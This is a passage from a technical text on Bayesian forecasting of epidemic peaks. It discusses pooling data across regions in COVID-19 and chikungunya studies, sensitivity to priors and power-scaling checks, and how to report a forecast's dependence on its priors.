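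A formal prior on the reporting fraction would have helped only if reporting had stayed the same. In 2005–06, the island had an estimated 250,000 cases and about 300,000 infections, a ratio of 83%. In 2025, doctors saw an estimated 195,800 patients for chikungunya, or 48% of the estimated infections. A forecaster who applied the 83% ratio to 2025 would have overestimated consultations by about 75%, even with a perfect forecast of infections. The comparison is rough, because the two case counts are defined differently and the survey could not distinguish immunity due to vaccination from immunity due to infection. The 48% also assumes that 20% of people were still immune from the first epidemic, and it would be 61% if 30% were.

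## COVID-19 in many countries: pooling during a first wave

In March 2020, COVID-19 forecasters had no equivalent of the chikungunya epidemics that had helped with forecasting Zika, so they used data from other countries going through the same epidemic. Outside China, cases were still rising in most of these countries.

### One growth curve for 251 regions

Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, pooled 251 countries and administrative regions, using data up to 29 March 2020. The median region had 25 days of data and 139 reported cases. The model is a growth curve for cumulative reported cases, not a compartmental model, so it assumes that growth will slow without representing a cause. For region i, the expected cumulative count t days after the first reported case is

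$$n_i(t) = d_i + \frac{a_i - d_i}{\left[1 + (t/c_i)^{b_i}\right]^{g_i}}.$$

When b is negative, the count rises from d at the start to a at the end. b sets how fast it rises, c sets roughly when growth begins to slow, and g sets how much the shape of the slowdown differs from that of the rise. Kriston pooled all five parameters by assuming that each follows a normal distribution across the regions.

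The curve also implies a date for the peak in new cases. Writing B for −b and finding where the curve is steepest gives

$$t_{\text{peak}} = c\left(\frac{gB - 1}{B + 1}\right)^{1/B},$$

provided that gB is greater than 1. Long before the peak, the curve is close to d + (a − d)(t/c)^{gB}. If gB is 4, doubling a − d and increasing c by 19% leaves this early curve unchanged. An epidemic that peaks on day 50 then looks the same at first as one twice the size that peaks on day 59. A region with only early data therefore has to get its final size and peak date largely from the other regions.

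Kriston compared the forecasts with the cumulative counts that followed. The typical error in the table is calculated from the published root mean squared error of the logarithms. A factor of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the actual count.

| | Two weeks | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error (factor) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 109% | 213% | 425% |
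| Regions with forecasts over three times the actual count | 7.2% | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Regions with forecasts under a third of the actual count | 12.4% | 19.5% | 28.7% |

The median error stayed below 20% at all three horizons because forecasts that were too high balanced those that were too low. At two months, the forecasts for almost half the regions were wrong by more than a factor of three. Kriston nevertheless describes the accuracy as very high at two weeks and notable at two months, partly on the basis of the R² between the logarithms of predicted and observed counts, which was still 0.93 at two months. But the regions had between 1 and 140,886 cases when the forecasts were made, so a forecast could be several times too high or too low and still put a region in roughly the right place among the others.

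Errors were largest in regions with few days of data or little growth since the first case, which are the regions pooling is supposed to help. Kriston did not fit the regions separately for comparison, so we can't tell from the study whether pooling made their forecasts better or worse. Kriston also did not score prediction intervals or peak dates.

The fitted curves were already too low on the day of the forecast, by about a third in the median region. This may be partly due to the curve's shape, because its early growth rate is about gB/t, which halves between day 10 and day 20, whereas an uncontrolled epidemic grows at a nearly constant rate.

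Some of the later errors were very large. Among regions that had at least 10,000 cases after two months, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 440 for Bangladesh, 110 for Belarus and 48 for India. The largest overestimate in this group was fourfold, for Austria. Selecting regions with many cases favours underestimates because it excludes regions where the epidemic stayed unexpectedly small. Still, Kriston thinks the errors reflect real differences in control measures, which were very successful in Austria and Switzerland and probably less effective in India, Bangladesh and Qatar.

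Kriston's curve also levels off in every region, whatever the data. By contrast, Castro and colleagues' separate forecast for Spain, made with data up to the same day, estimated only a 26% chance that confinement would produce a peak.

### Pooled and separate forecasts for 40 countries

Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020), in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, did compare pooled forecasts with separate ones. They fitted cumulative cases in 40 countries with the Richards curve,

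$$f(t) = \theta_1\left[1 + \xi e^{-\theta_2(t - \theta_3)}\right]^{-1/\xi},$$

where θ₁ is the final number of cases, θ₂ controls the speed of growth and ξ the asymmetry. They call θ₃ the lag phase. It is also the day on which new cases peak, because the slope of the curve is greatest when t equals θ₃. Time runs from 22 January in every country, so pooling θ₃ pulls the countries' peaks towards a common calendar date.

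The group compared three models. The first fitted each country separately, and the second pooled θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ across countries. The third also pooled them, but let their averages depend on 45 characteristics, such as distance from China and median age. Each forecast covered the final 2 to 28 days before 14 May 2020. Adding the characteristics made little difference, but both pooled models had a lower mean squared error than the separate fits at every horizon, and the gap tended to widen as the horizon grew.

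This is direct evidence that pooling can help, but the evidence comes mainly from countries with many cases. The measure averages squared errors in case counts, so a 5% error in the US count on 14 May adds as much to it as a 28% error in Russia's. The pooled models might have done worse in many small countries without noticeably changing this average. The test also used data up to at least 16 April, when several large epidemics were already near or past their first peak.

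The pooled model also assumes that errors are the same size, in numbers of cases, for every country. An error that is trivial for the United States, with 1.4 million cases, would be very large for Malaysia, whose forecast total was below 10,000. The model therefore gives a small country's own counts too little weight and pulls its curve too strongly towards the group.

To estimate when growth would slow, Lee and colleagues calculated the date on which each country would reach a share q of its final total:

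$$t_q = \theta_3 - \frac{1}{\theta_2}\ln\left[\frac{(1/q)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right].$$

They published these dates only for the pooled model with country characteristics, so the effect of pooling on them is unknown.

| | Forecast final total | 90% reached | 99% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,760,569 | 30 May | 16 July |
| Russia | 648,190 | 27 June | 11 August |
| United Kingdom | 303,715 | 2 June | 19 July |
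| Brazil | 503,271 | 16 June | 16 July |

The dates also show roughly when the model predicted new cases would peak. Near the end of the curve, the number of remaining cases falls by a factor of ten every ln(10)/θ₂ days. The published dates for Brazil are about 30 days apart, which gives a θ₂ of about 0.08 per day and a peak around 18 May, a few days after the data ended. The same calculation gives a peak in mid-May for Russia and mid-April for the United States.

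The forecast for Brazil was far too low, since the country passed a million reported cases in June. The US total also did not level off as forecast, because new cases rose again from mid-June.

Fitting a region separately did not necessarily give a better forecast. *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* describes a Richards curve fitted to the Brazilian state of São Paulo alone a few weeks later. The curve closely matched the cases reported by then, but it predicted a peak on 28 August and a final total of 2.28 million cases, four and a half times what the pooled model had predicted for the whole of Brazil. The article calls such estimates "highly unrealistic", because a good fit to past cases does not guarantee that the epidemic will continue along the same curve.

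### Pooling the effects of lockdowns

Instead of pooling the whole course of an epidemic, a model can pool the effects of the measures that governments use against it. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, did this for 11 countries, using deaths up to 4 May. Their aim was to estimate past effects on transmission, not to forecast peaks. In simplified form, the reproduction number in country m at time t is

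$$R_m(t) = R_{0,m}\exp\left[-\sum_k \alpha_k I_{k,m}(t) - \beta_m L_m(t)\right].$$

The indicator I is 1 once measure k is in force, and L is 1 once the country's last measure is in force. Each country has its own initial reproduction number, R₀,ₘ. The model completely pools the effects α of school closures, bans on public events, lockdowns and other measures, so they are the same in every country. The only part of the measures' effects that varies between countries is β, a partially pooled adjustment to the effect of the last measure.

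The model estimated that lockdown reduced transmission by 81%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 87%. By 4 May the reproduction number was below 1 in all 11 countries and averaged 0.66, down from about 3.8 at the start.

Pooling was useful because changes in infections show up in deaths only after two or three weeks. A country that has just locked down has almost no evidence of its own about the lockdown's effect, but a country that locked down earlier may have some. Flaxman and colleagues note that the model applies a signal from even one country to all the others, and acknowledge that this can make early estimates too high or too low.

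A forecaster could use such an estimate to judge whether a lockdown will produce a peak. An 81% reduction lowers a reproduction number of 3.8 to 0.72, so infections would fall. But if the number started at 5.6, the upper end of the published range, the same reduction would lower it only to 1.06, and infections would keep growing slowly unless other measures reduced transmission further.

The model makes the strong assumption that transmission changes only when a measure begins. Too few people had been infected for immunity to matter much, so infections in the model can peak only when a measure pushes the reproduction number below 1. Even if people had started staying at home a week before the lockdown, the model would still place the peak at the start of a measure.

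### The Swedish exception

Critics who reran the published code argued that the data could not separate the effects of individual measures. Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, yet its deaths also fell. The model fit this decline by estimating that Sweden's ban on public events, its last measure, had cut transmission by 71%, while the same ban had cut it by less than 2% in the other ten countries.

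The country adjustment β made this possible. In the ten countries with lockdowns, it changed transmission by −24% to +18%. On the model's logarithmic scale, Sweden's adjustment was about 4.5 times as large as the largest of these. Without it, the model fitted the Swedish data badly. The preprint had attached the adjustment to lockdown, so Sweden, which had no lockdown, had no adjustment. The critics argued that plots from a model without Sweden's adjustment would have exposed the problem.

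When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the model attributed most of the reduction in transmission to the new one. Such changes are easy to justify, because Sweden closed its high schools and universities but not its elementary schools, and it limited gatherings to 500 people on 12 March and to 50 on 29 March. The critics accepted that the measures had reduced transmission overall, but they objected to the claim that lockdown was especially effective, because countries had introduced several measures within days of one another.

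Flaxman and colleagues replied in *Nature* later in 2020. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that they could not separate the effects of measures other than lockdown. They had also reported there that the estimated effect of lockdown stayed large when it was fully independent in each country, and that the conclusion about reproduction numbers below 1 held without pooling. These checks support the overall fall in transmission more strongly than the estimates for individual measures. Even with an independent effect for each country, the model could attribute to lockdown the effects of measures introduced a few days earlier.

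For a forecast, this division matters most when another country introduces only some of the measures. The critics also pointed out that a forecaster cannot know whether a country's latest measure will be its last, and so cannot know when to apply the adjustment. *Epidemia*, which some of the same researchers wrote, warns that the effects of measures introduced in sequence may be hard to separate.

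### American cities and counties

Fitting each region separately avoids assuming that a measure works equally well everywhere. *Daily Forecasting of Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease with Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Lin, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) fitted a compartmental model to each of the 15 largest US metropolitan areas, with uniform priors and no pooling. The model has 25 groups, including people who keep their distance from others. The researchers had also been fitting single-peak growth curves, but stopped in June 2020 because all 15 areas had gone through several waves.

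In Phoenix, new cases began to exceed the forecasts in early June. The group treated two consecutive days above the 97.5th percentile as a warning, which should happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. They then added a second period of social distancing to the model and estimated that the share of people keeping their distance had fallen from 49% to 38% around 24 May. Similar changes explained the rise in four other areas, with estimated dates from 19 April in Miami to 12 June in San Francisco. A model that assumed the same date everywhere would have been wrong by weeks in some areas.

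Lin and colleagues estimated seven quantities for each area and fixed 14 others, most of which described the disease, such as the recovery rates. The fits were not fully independent, because every area had the same recovery rates. This is complete pooling of those rates, with a prior that allows no uncertainty. The forecasts were accurate only over short periods and needed continual updating.

Many US counties have too few cases for a separate fit. Storlie, Rojas and colleagues (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Stochastic Spatiotemporal SIR Modeling and Prediction*, modelled all 3,109 counties in the contiguous United States together, with transmission rates that vary by county and day. Each county's baseline rate is pulled towards those of its neighbours. If φ is the logarithm of the baseline rate and μ its national average, the expected value for a county, given its neighbours,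 is

$$E(\phi_i \mid \text{neighbours}) = \mu + \rho\,(\bar\phi_{\text{neighbours}} - \mu).$$

If ρ is 0.9 and the neighbours average 0.20 above the national figure, the model predicts that the county will be 0.18 above it. This suits a rural county whose residents work in a neighbouring county, but it could give a misleading estimate for a city surrounded by countryside.

Storlie and colleagues used the model to plan hospital capacity at the Mayo Clinic. A forecast made on 1 November 2020 came close to the later rise and fall in the number of COVID-19 patients, both at the clinic's Rochester hospital and across Minnesota. The epidemic was already in its third national wave when the forecast was made, so the model had much more data than would be available in a first wave. The researchers show the result in graphs, without giving scores or comparing the model with separate fits for each county,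 so it is not clear how much the pooling contributed.

### Letting the data set the amount of pooling

Bouranis and colleagues compared pooled and separate forecasts for 11 European countries, using the Gaussian process model they also applied to chikungunya. Here the curves describe the logarithm of the effective reproduction number. This logarithm crosses zero when infections peak or reach a low. The model estimates how much of each country's variation follows a common European curve.

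The data run from 10 December 2021 to 25 March 2022, long after the first wave. The group fitted the models to the first 63 days, then forecast one week ahead and refitted them every week for six weeks. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Type of curve | Pooling | Settings | Log score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Partial | Separate for each country | −1,862 | 0.0067 |
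| Smooth | None | Separate for each country | −1,810 | 0.0072 |
| Smooth | Partial | Common | −1,622 | 0.0081 |
| Smooth | None | Common | −1,584 | 0.0081 |
| Rough | Partial | Separate for each country | −386 | 0.0584 |
| Rough | None | Separate for each country | −327 | 0.0581 |

The settings are the variance of each country's own curve and how quickly that curve changes. With separate settings and smooth curves, pooling reduced the average error by 7%. Choosing smooth curves instead of rough ones reduced it almost ninefold, so the assumption about how transmission changes over time mattered far more than pooling. Smooth curves probably did better because the data were estimates from a statistical model, not raw case counts.

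The estimated shared fraction was 68% for Poland and 60% for Estonia, but 2% for the United Kingdom and 1% for Finland. The model could therefore leave Finland almost unpooled without anyone specifying in advance that it was unusual. But the model had nine weeks of daily estimates before its first forecast, and it predicted only one week ahead. A forecaster with three weeks of cases would have much less evidence about which countries to pool.

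The group also pooled COVID-19 deaths from March to September 2020 across four age groups in England. The benefit of pooling depended on the prior for the shape of the curves. With rough curves, the age groups shared 92% of the variation in transmission, and pooling greatly improved the model's score on the gap-filling test also used for chikungunya. With smooth curves, pooling brought no clear improvement.

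### Lockdown dates, testing and late epidemics

Suppose two regions have identical epidemics growing at 0.20 per day. One locks down on day 20 and the other on day 30, and each lockdown makes infections fall immediately. Their case counts are the same up to day 20, but the second epidemic peaks ten days later and e², or about 7.4, times as high. A model that pools growth curves by days since the first case and ignores lockdown dates would treat the first region's peak as evidence that the second is about to peak too. Including the dates solves this problem only if the lockdowns have similar effects.

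Changes in testing can also look like changes in transmission. *Nowcasting COVID‐19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak* warns that testing and tracing practices varied greatly over time and between places. If tests double every week, infections growing at 0.10 per day can appear to grow at 0.20. When testing stops expanding, reported growth halves even though transmission has not changed. A growth curve fitted to these counts would wrongly suggest that the peak is approaching, and pooling could carry the error into forecasts for regions where testing has not changed.

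Storlie and colleagues address this by letting the chance of detecting an infection depend on the number of tests per person. They had test numbers only for whole states, so they estimated the number of tests in each county.

Data from regions with early epidemics can distort forecasts for other regions even if the data are good. Before 29 March 2020, evidence about how a COVID-19 epidemic slows came largely from China, where strict controls had brought cases down in February. Kriston's data included Hubei, where the pandemic began. Such regions probably strongly influenced the shared distribution of final sizes and peak dates, because their curves had already levelled off. If so, the forecasts for Bangladesh and India, whose epidemics had barely begun, depended on the assumption that these countries would control the disease about as well as the early regions had. Kriston suggests pooling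 a region mainly with others like it, but in March 2020 a forecaster would have had to choose those regions before knowing which governments could control their epidemics.

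## How to report what a peak forecast owes to its prior

Kriston's readers had no unpooled forecasts for comparison, so they could not tell how much the forecasts for Bangladesh and India depended on other regions. Forecasters can show this dependence by publishing their priors, the peak those priors imply before any data are used, and the peaks they would forecast under other defensible priors.

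### A table of priors

The starting point is a table that lists every prior and the evidence for it, including the priors on the reporting fraction and the variation between regions. Fixed values, such as the infectious period or the population size, belong in the table too.

*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (Temfack and Wyse, 2026) includes a table like this for COVID-19 in Ireland between March and July 2022. Temfack and Wyse had no antibody survey from that period, so they based their priors for the reporting fraction on the rules about who could get a PCR test and on a 2020 survey that had found about three infections for every confirmed case. The priors have means of 18% for people under 25 and 42% for those aged 65 and over, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Case counts alone cannot identify these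 fractions, so Temfack and Wyse deliberately chose narrow priors, and the data barely changed them.

A published table also lets readers catch mistakes, such as the Swiss population of 47 million in Karami and colleagues' fits. It should show whether the second number in a normal distribution is a variance or a standard deviation, which readers of the San Francisco study had to work out themselves.

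### The peak that the priors imply

The forecaster then simulates epidemics from the priors alone and publishes the median and 95% interval for the peak date and size beside those from the posterior. Suppose the forecast for the simulated city of one million uses the Irish prior on the reporting fraction for people under 25, and R0 is known to be 2. New infections peak at 35,000 a day, so the prior alone puts the reported peak between about 4,600 and 8,100 cases a day. A uniform prior would put it between about 900 and 34,000. If the posterior interval is also 4,600 to 8,100, readers can see that the early cases did not change the forecast peak size.

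These simulations can also expose bad priors, as they did in *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models*. The researchers plotted the observed curve of intensive-care occupancy in Germany over 10,000 simulated curves, then narrowed their priors. They fitted the model to the same observed curve, so the data influenced the priors as well as the likelihood.

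This check cannot test what the priors imply about the peak itself when the forecast is made before the peak, as Kobayashi and colleagues' forecast for Japan was. The forecaster can still compare the simulated peaks with those of past epidemics, or with hard limits such as population size. If the comparison leads the forecaster to revise the priors, they should publish the peaks implied by both the original and revised versions.

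### Refitting under other priors

Next, the forecaster refits the model under several priors named in advance. Each prior needs a source that a sceptical colleague could accept, such as an earlier epidemic, a survey or a published range of estimates. If there are several regions, the forecaster also fits the model with no pooling, partial pooling and complete pooling.

The table below shows the results for region A, which had reported 27 cases in three weeks. The last column uses a planning horizon of 30 days. Every row except the last assumes 50% reporting, and t is the standard deviation of growth rates between regions.

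| Forecast for region A | Median peak | 95% interval | Probability of a peak by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the other regions (t = 0.03), before A's cases | day 39 | days 29–58 | 4% |
| No pooling | day 23 | days 17–38 | 87% |
| Partial pooling, t = 0.06 | day 29 | days 22–45 | 56% |
| Partial pooling, t estimated with a full hierarchical model | day 33 | days 22–45 | 33% |
| Partial pooling, t = 0.03 | day 34 | days 27–46 | 14% |
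| Complete pooling | day 39 | days 34–45 | under 1% |
| Partial pooling, t = 0.03, 5% reporting | day 23 | days 18–31 | 96% |

The medians differ by up to 16 days, but the probabilities in the last column disagree more seriously. A hospital that needs 30 days to hire staff would almost certainly be ready in time according to the complete-pooling forecast, but would probably be late according to the no-pooling forecast.

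Changing one assumption at a time can also understate the range of forecasts. With both no pooling and 5% reporting, the median peak is day 16, a week earlier than the earliest median in the table, and the interval runs from day 11 to day 26. The forecaster should include at least some combinations of changes.

The choice of which priors to vary matters as much as the number of refits. Temfack and Wyse tested their prior for how susceptible each age group was at the start by replacing a beta distribution with a narrower lognormal one. The estimates were very similar except in the first days, but both distributions are centred on similar values, and the data soon outweigh either of them. They did not vary the reporting fractions, which the data could not correct. That was reasonable for their two-week forecasts, because their model does not track how many people are still susceptible, so a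 constant reporting fraction has little effect. In a forecast of an SIR peak, the prior on the reporting fraction would be the first to vary.

Large case counts can make some priors unimportant. Sebastian and Minin (2025), in *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference*, compared six models with different priors for how the reproduction number changes over time. In Los Angeles County (about 10 million people), five of the six showed clearly by late November 2020 that the epidemic was growing. The models differed more in San Francisco (about 800,000 people), which had far fewer cases. However, the models estimated current transmission rather than a future peak, and we cannot tell from a large case count what share of infections it represents.

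The study also shows why forecasters should test priors on the data available at the time. When Sebastian and Minin fitted complete simulated outbreaks, the default prior in EpiNow2, a widely used package, gave some of the narrowest 95% intervals for the reproduction number, averaging 0.22 wide. When they updated the fits week by week in one of those outbreaks, the same prior gave the widest intervals of the six for the latest week, at 0.72.

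One run of the Irish model took about 11 hours on 16 processor cores, so fitting nine versions would take about four days on the same machine. The German model took about 17 minutes to fit to a month of data with standard sampling and about one minute with a neural network, though the network generally gave wider intervals. When refitting is too slow, the forecaster can check for some kinds of sensitivity using a single fit.

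### Power-scaling

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, describe a way to do this. They raise the prior to a power α close to 1, which changes the posterior to

$$p_\alpha(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)^{\alpha}\, p(y \mid \theta).$$

Raising the prior to a power α strengthens it if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. For example, a normal prior with standard deviation σ keeps its mean, but its standard deviation becomes σ/√α. Raising the likelihood to a power instead has roughly the effect of adding or removing observations.

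There is no need to refit the model, because the forecaster already has thousands of draws from the original posterior. Each draw θₛ gets a weight of

$$w_s = p(\theta_s)^{\alpha - 1}$$

for a change to the prior, or p(y | θₛ)^(α−1) for a change to the likelihood. Every draw also has its own simulated peak, so the weighted draws give a new median and interval for the peak date and size. The method, called importance sampling, becomes unreliable if a few draws get most of the weight. The group's R package, priorsense, smooths the largest weights and warns the user when the result is untrustworthy.

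To measure sensitivity, the package raises and lowers α by 1% and calculates how quickly the posterior distribution changes. The group treats a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal distribution, 0.05 corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

In region A, the prior for the growth rate has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Doubling the strength of this prior moves the median peak from day 34 to day 36, and halving it moves the median to day 32. Doubling or halving the strength of the likelihood has exactly the opposite effect. At α = 1, the growth rate shifts by about half a posterior standard deviation per doubling, which is above the group's threshold.

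### A dominant prior or a conflict

The combination of the two sensitivities indicates what kind of problem there is:

| Sensitive to the prior | Sensitive to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Little or none | The prior dominates, or the data are weak |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |

Early in an epidemic, the reporting fraction usually belongs in the second row, because strengthening the prior narrows its posterior distribution while strengthening the likelihood barely changes it.

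Region A's growth rate belongs in the third row. Its own cases give an estimate of 0.30 and the other regions give 0.18, so giving either source more weight moves the estimate away from the other. The conflict is mild. If the prior were right, about 7% of regions with so few cases would have an estimate at least this far from the prior mean, so one among eleven would be unremarkable. Kallioinen and colleagues stress that sensitivity is not a fault in itself, and that analysts should not keep adjusting priors until the warnings disappear.

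They also found a possible conflict in Flaxman and colleagues' model of COVID-19 deaths in Europe. The model draws each country's R0 from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation κ, which plays the same role as t for region A. The prior on κ noticeably affected predicted deaths between about day 30 and day 70, most of all in Germany, where strengthening this prior and strengthening the likelihood moved the day 50 prediction in opposite directions. They concluded that the choice of prior needed careful justification.

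For a complicated model, Kallioinen and colleagues recommend checking predictions instead of parameters that are hard to interpret. A peak forecaster would therefore first report how sensitive the peak's date and size are to the prior. The results fit in a short table. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), a study of young psychiatric patients with autism, includes one such table for a partially pooled model and another for an unpooled one.

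A different package, *bayprior* (2026), can check for conflicts between a prior and data before any model is fitted. It does this only for priors simple enough for an exact formula, such as a beta prior on a proportion. A forecaster could use it to compare a prior on the reporting fraction with survey results, but not to check the prior for a whole SEIR model.

### What power-scaling misses

A uniform prior stays the same when raised to any power, so power-scaling cannot detect its influence. If the full hierarchical model for region A has flat priors on both the group mean and t, the measured prior sensitivity will be zero, even though the table shows how much the forecast depends on t. The measured sensitivity would also be zero for the uniform priors on transmission and recovery rates in the San Francisco and Spanish fits.

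Power-scaling also cannot shift a prior without changing its shape. Doubling the strength of the Irish prior for people under 25 reduces its standard deviation from 2.5 to 1.8 percentage points but leaves its mean at about 18%. The forecaster has to refit the model to find out what would happen if the true figure were 9%.

Because the method only reweights existing draws, it cannot restore values that the original prior excluded, such as an October influenza peak in Brooks and colleagues' forecasts. It also cannot find an explanation that the sampling algorithm missed, as probably happened in some of the San Francisco fits. It does not test assumptions outside the priors, such as constant transmission.

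In a hierarchical model, the forecaster should scale only the top-level priors, such as those on the group mean and t. Also scaling the distribution of the regional growth rates would change those rates twice, perhaps in opposite directions. Scaling the likelihood is like adding cases in each region, not adding regions, so it shows little about whether ten regions are enough to estimate t.

Power-scaling, which tests small changes to a prior, can miss some of the prior's effects even when the prior is proper. Kallioinen and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to data on 50 children with ear infections, using several priors for the variation between children. Under one unreasonable prior, power-scaling flagged the variation as sensitive to the prior but did not flag the treatment effects, even though their estimates differed from those under the other priors. Power-scaling is therefore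 a useful warning, but it cannot replace refitting the model under substantially different priors.

### What the reporting guidelines require

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the EPIFORGE guidelines, the first reporting checklist for epidemic forecasts. A panel of 46 modellers and forecast users helped choose its 19 items, none of which mentions priors.

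Several checklist items come close to requiring forecasters to report how the prior affects the peak. Under these items, forecasters should document their fitting method fully and state the model's assumptions with references, which would cover a table of priors if they regard priors as assumptions. They should also present and explain the uncertainty in their results, but they can do this with a single prediction interval instead of a sensitivity analysis. A forecaster could therefore satisfy the checklist without revealing that a different prior would move the forecast peak by two weeks.

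The checklist does have places for this information. One item is a comparison with a simple benchmark where possible, and the forecast from the priors alone would be a good benchmark. If the final forecast is no more accurate than that one over many regions, the early cases have not improved it. Other items are a justified forecast horizon, a nontechnical summary and, for published forecast data, a version number with a date. Pollett and colleagues intended the items as reporting standards, not as advice on how to forecast, so adding one on priors would not require any particular method.

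### A sample statement

A public forecast for region A could read as follows:

> Daily reported cases in region A will probably peak between 22 and 45 days from now, with a central forecast of day 33 and about a one-in-three chance of a peak within 30 days. Region A has reported only 27 cases, so this date depends heavily on information from ten other regions. Region A's own cases point to day 23, and the other regions point to day 39. If half of all infections are reported, the peak will be about 5,500 reported cases a day. If only 5% are, it will be about 550 a day and will come about 11 days earlier. The cases so far cannot show which is right, but an antibody survey could. The forecast assumes that behaviour and policy stay the same. The full list of priors, dated before the model was run, is available with the results under each one.

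The peak heights assume the region now reports about five cases a day, which is consistent with its 27 cases. The statement gives one central forecast and shows which missing information would change that forecast most.

### One forecast or several

If all seven versions of the forecast lead to the same decision, the forecaster can simply tell the hospital manager so. The manager may not want seven forecasts of the peak, and showing them all can make a strong forecast look as doubtful as a weak one. A hospital that needs one week to open extra beds can wait a few days for more data even under the earliest forecast above, whose interval starts on day 11. The full table matters more to a hospital that needs 30 days to hire staff.

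Alternatively, the forecaster can combine the versions into one forecast by drawing equal numbers of simulated peaks from the fits with no pooling, partial pooling (t = 0.03) and complete pooling. The combined forecast has a median of day 35, a 95% interval from day 18 to day 45 and a 33% probability of a peak by day 30. The 33% is an average of 87%, 14% and almost zero, which a decision-maker needs to know only if they doubt the equal weights.

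Averaging the ends of the three intervals, which differs from forming a mixture, gives days 26 to 43. This interval is narrower than two of the original three and hides much of the disagreement among them. The table compares the options for two possible peak dates using the interval score, where lower is better.

| | 95% interval | Score if the peak is on day 24 | Score if the peak is on day 40 |
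|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | days 17–38 | 21 | 101 |
| Partial pooling, t = 0.03 | days 27–46 | 139 | 19 |
| Complete pooling | days 34–45 | 411 | 11 |
| Mixture | days 18–45 | 27 | 27 |
| Averaged interval ends | days 26–43 | 97 | 17 |

The mixture is never the best choice here, but it avoids the large penalties. Unequal weights could improve it if the forecaster knew which version to trust more. Region A's own data hardly help decide that, because its estimated growth rate is only about 1.3 times as probable under partial pooling as under complete pooling. The weights would therefore have to come from earlier forecasts.

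A more serious objection is that forecasters can choose the set of priors to suit themselves. Someone who wanted region A's forecast to look robust could publish only the fits with t at 0.015 and 0.03, which put the peak on days 37 and 34. Someone who wanted to discredit it could add an absurd prior and point to the very wide range that results. Even researchers with no such motive may adjust priors after seeing the data, as happened in the German study.

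Publishing a dated list of priors in advance makes this harder. It works best for seasonal influenza, where forecasters can set the list every autumn. For a new disease, the first cases may arrive before anyone has thought about priors, but forecasters can still set a list after the first week and apply it to later data. A strict rule against changes would do harm. In 2017, for example, Moss and colleagues had good reason to revise their reporting probabilities because more Australians with symptoms sought tests. In such cases, forecasters can publish the revised forecast as a new version and keep updating the old one beside it.

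Forecasters can then score every version after the peak, including the prior alone and the mixture. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* that the mean absolute error and the weighted interval score place most emphasis on periods with high counts. Scores for weekly cases therefore penalize a badly forecast peak, but they do not show whether the error was in its date or its height, so the date and height need separate scores.

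A single outcome cannot show which prior was best, since complete pooling scores worst in the table if region A peaks on day 24 and best if it peaks on day 40. Scores from many regions help, but forecasts for regions in the same wave share errors, such as those caused by a national change in testing. Influenza forecasters can accumulate scores over many seasons, but forecasters of a new disease may have to use equal weights, or weights from an earlier epidemic that may not resemble the current one.
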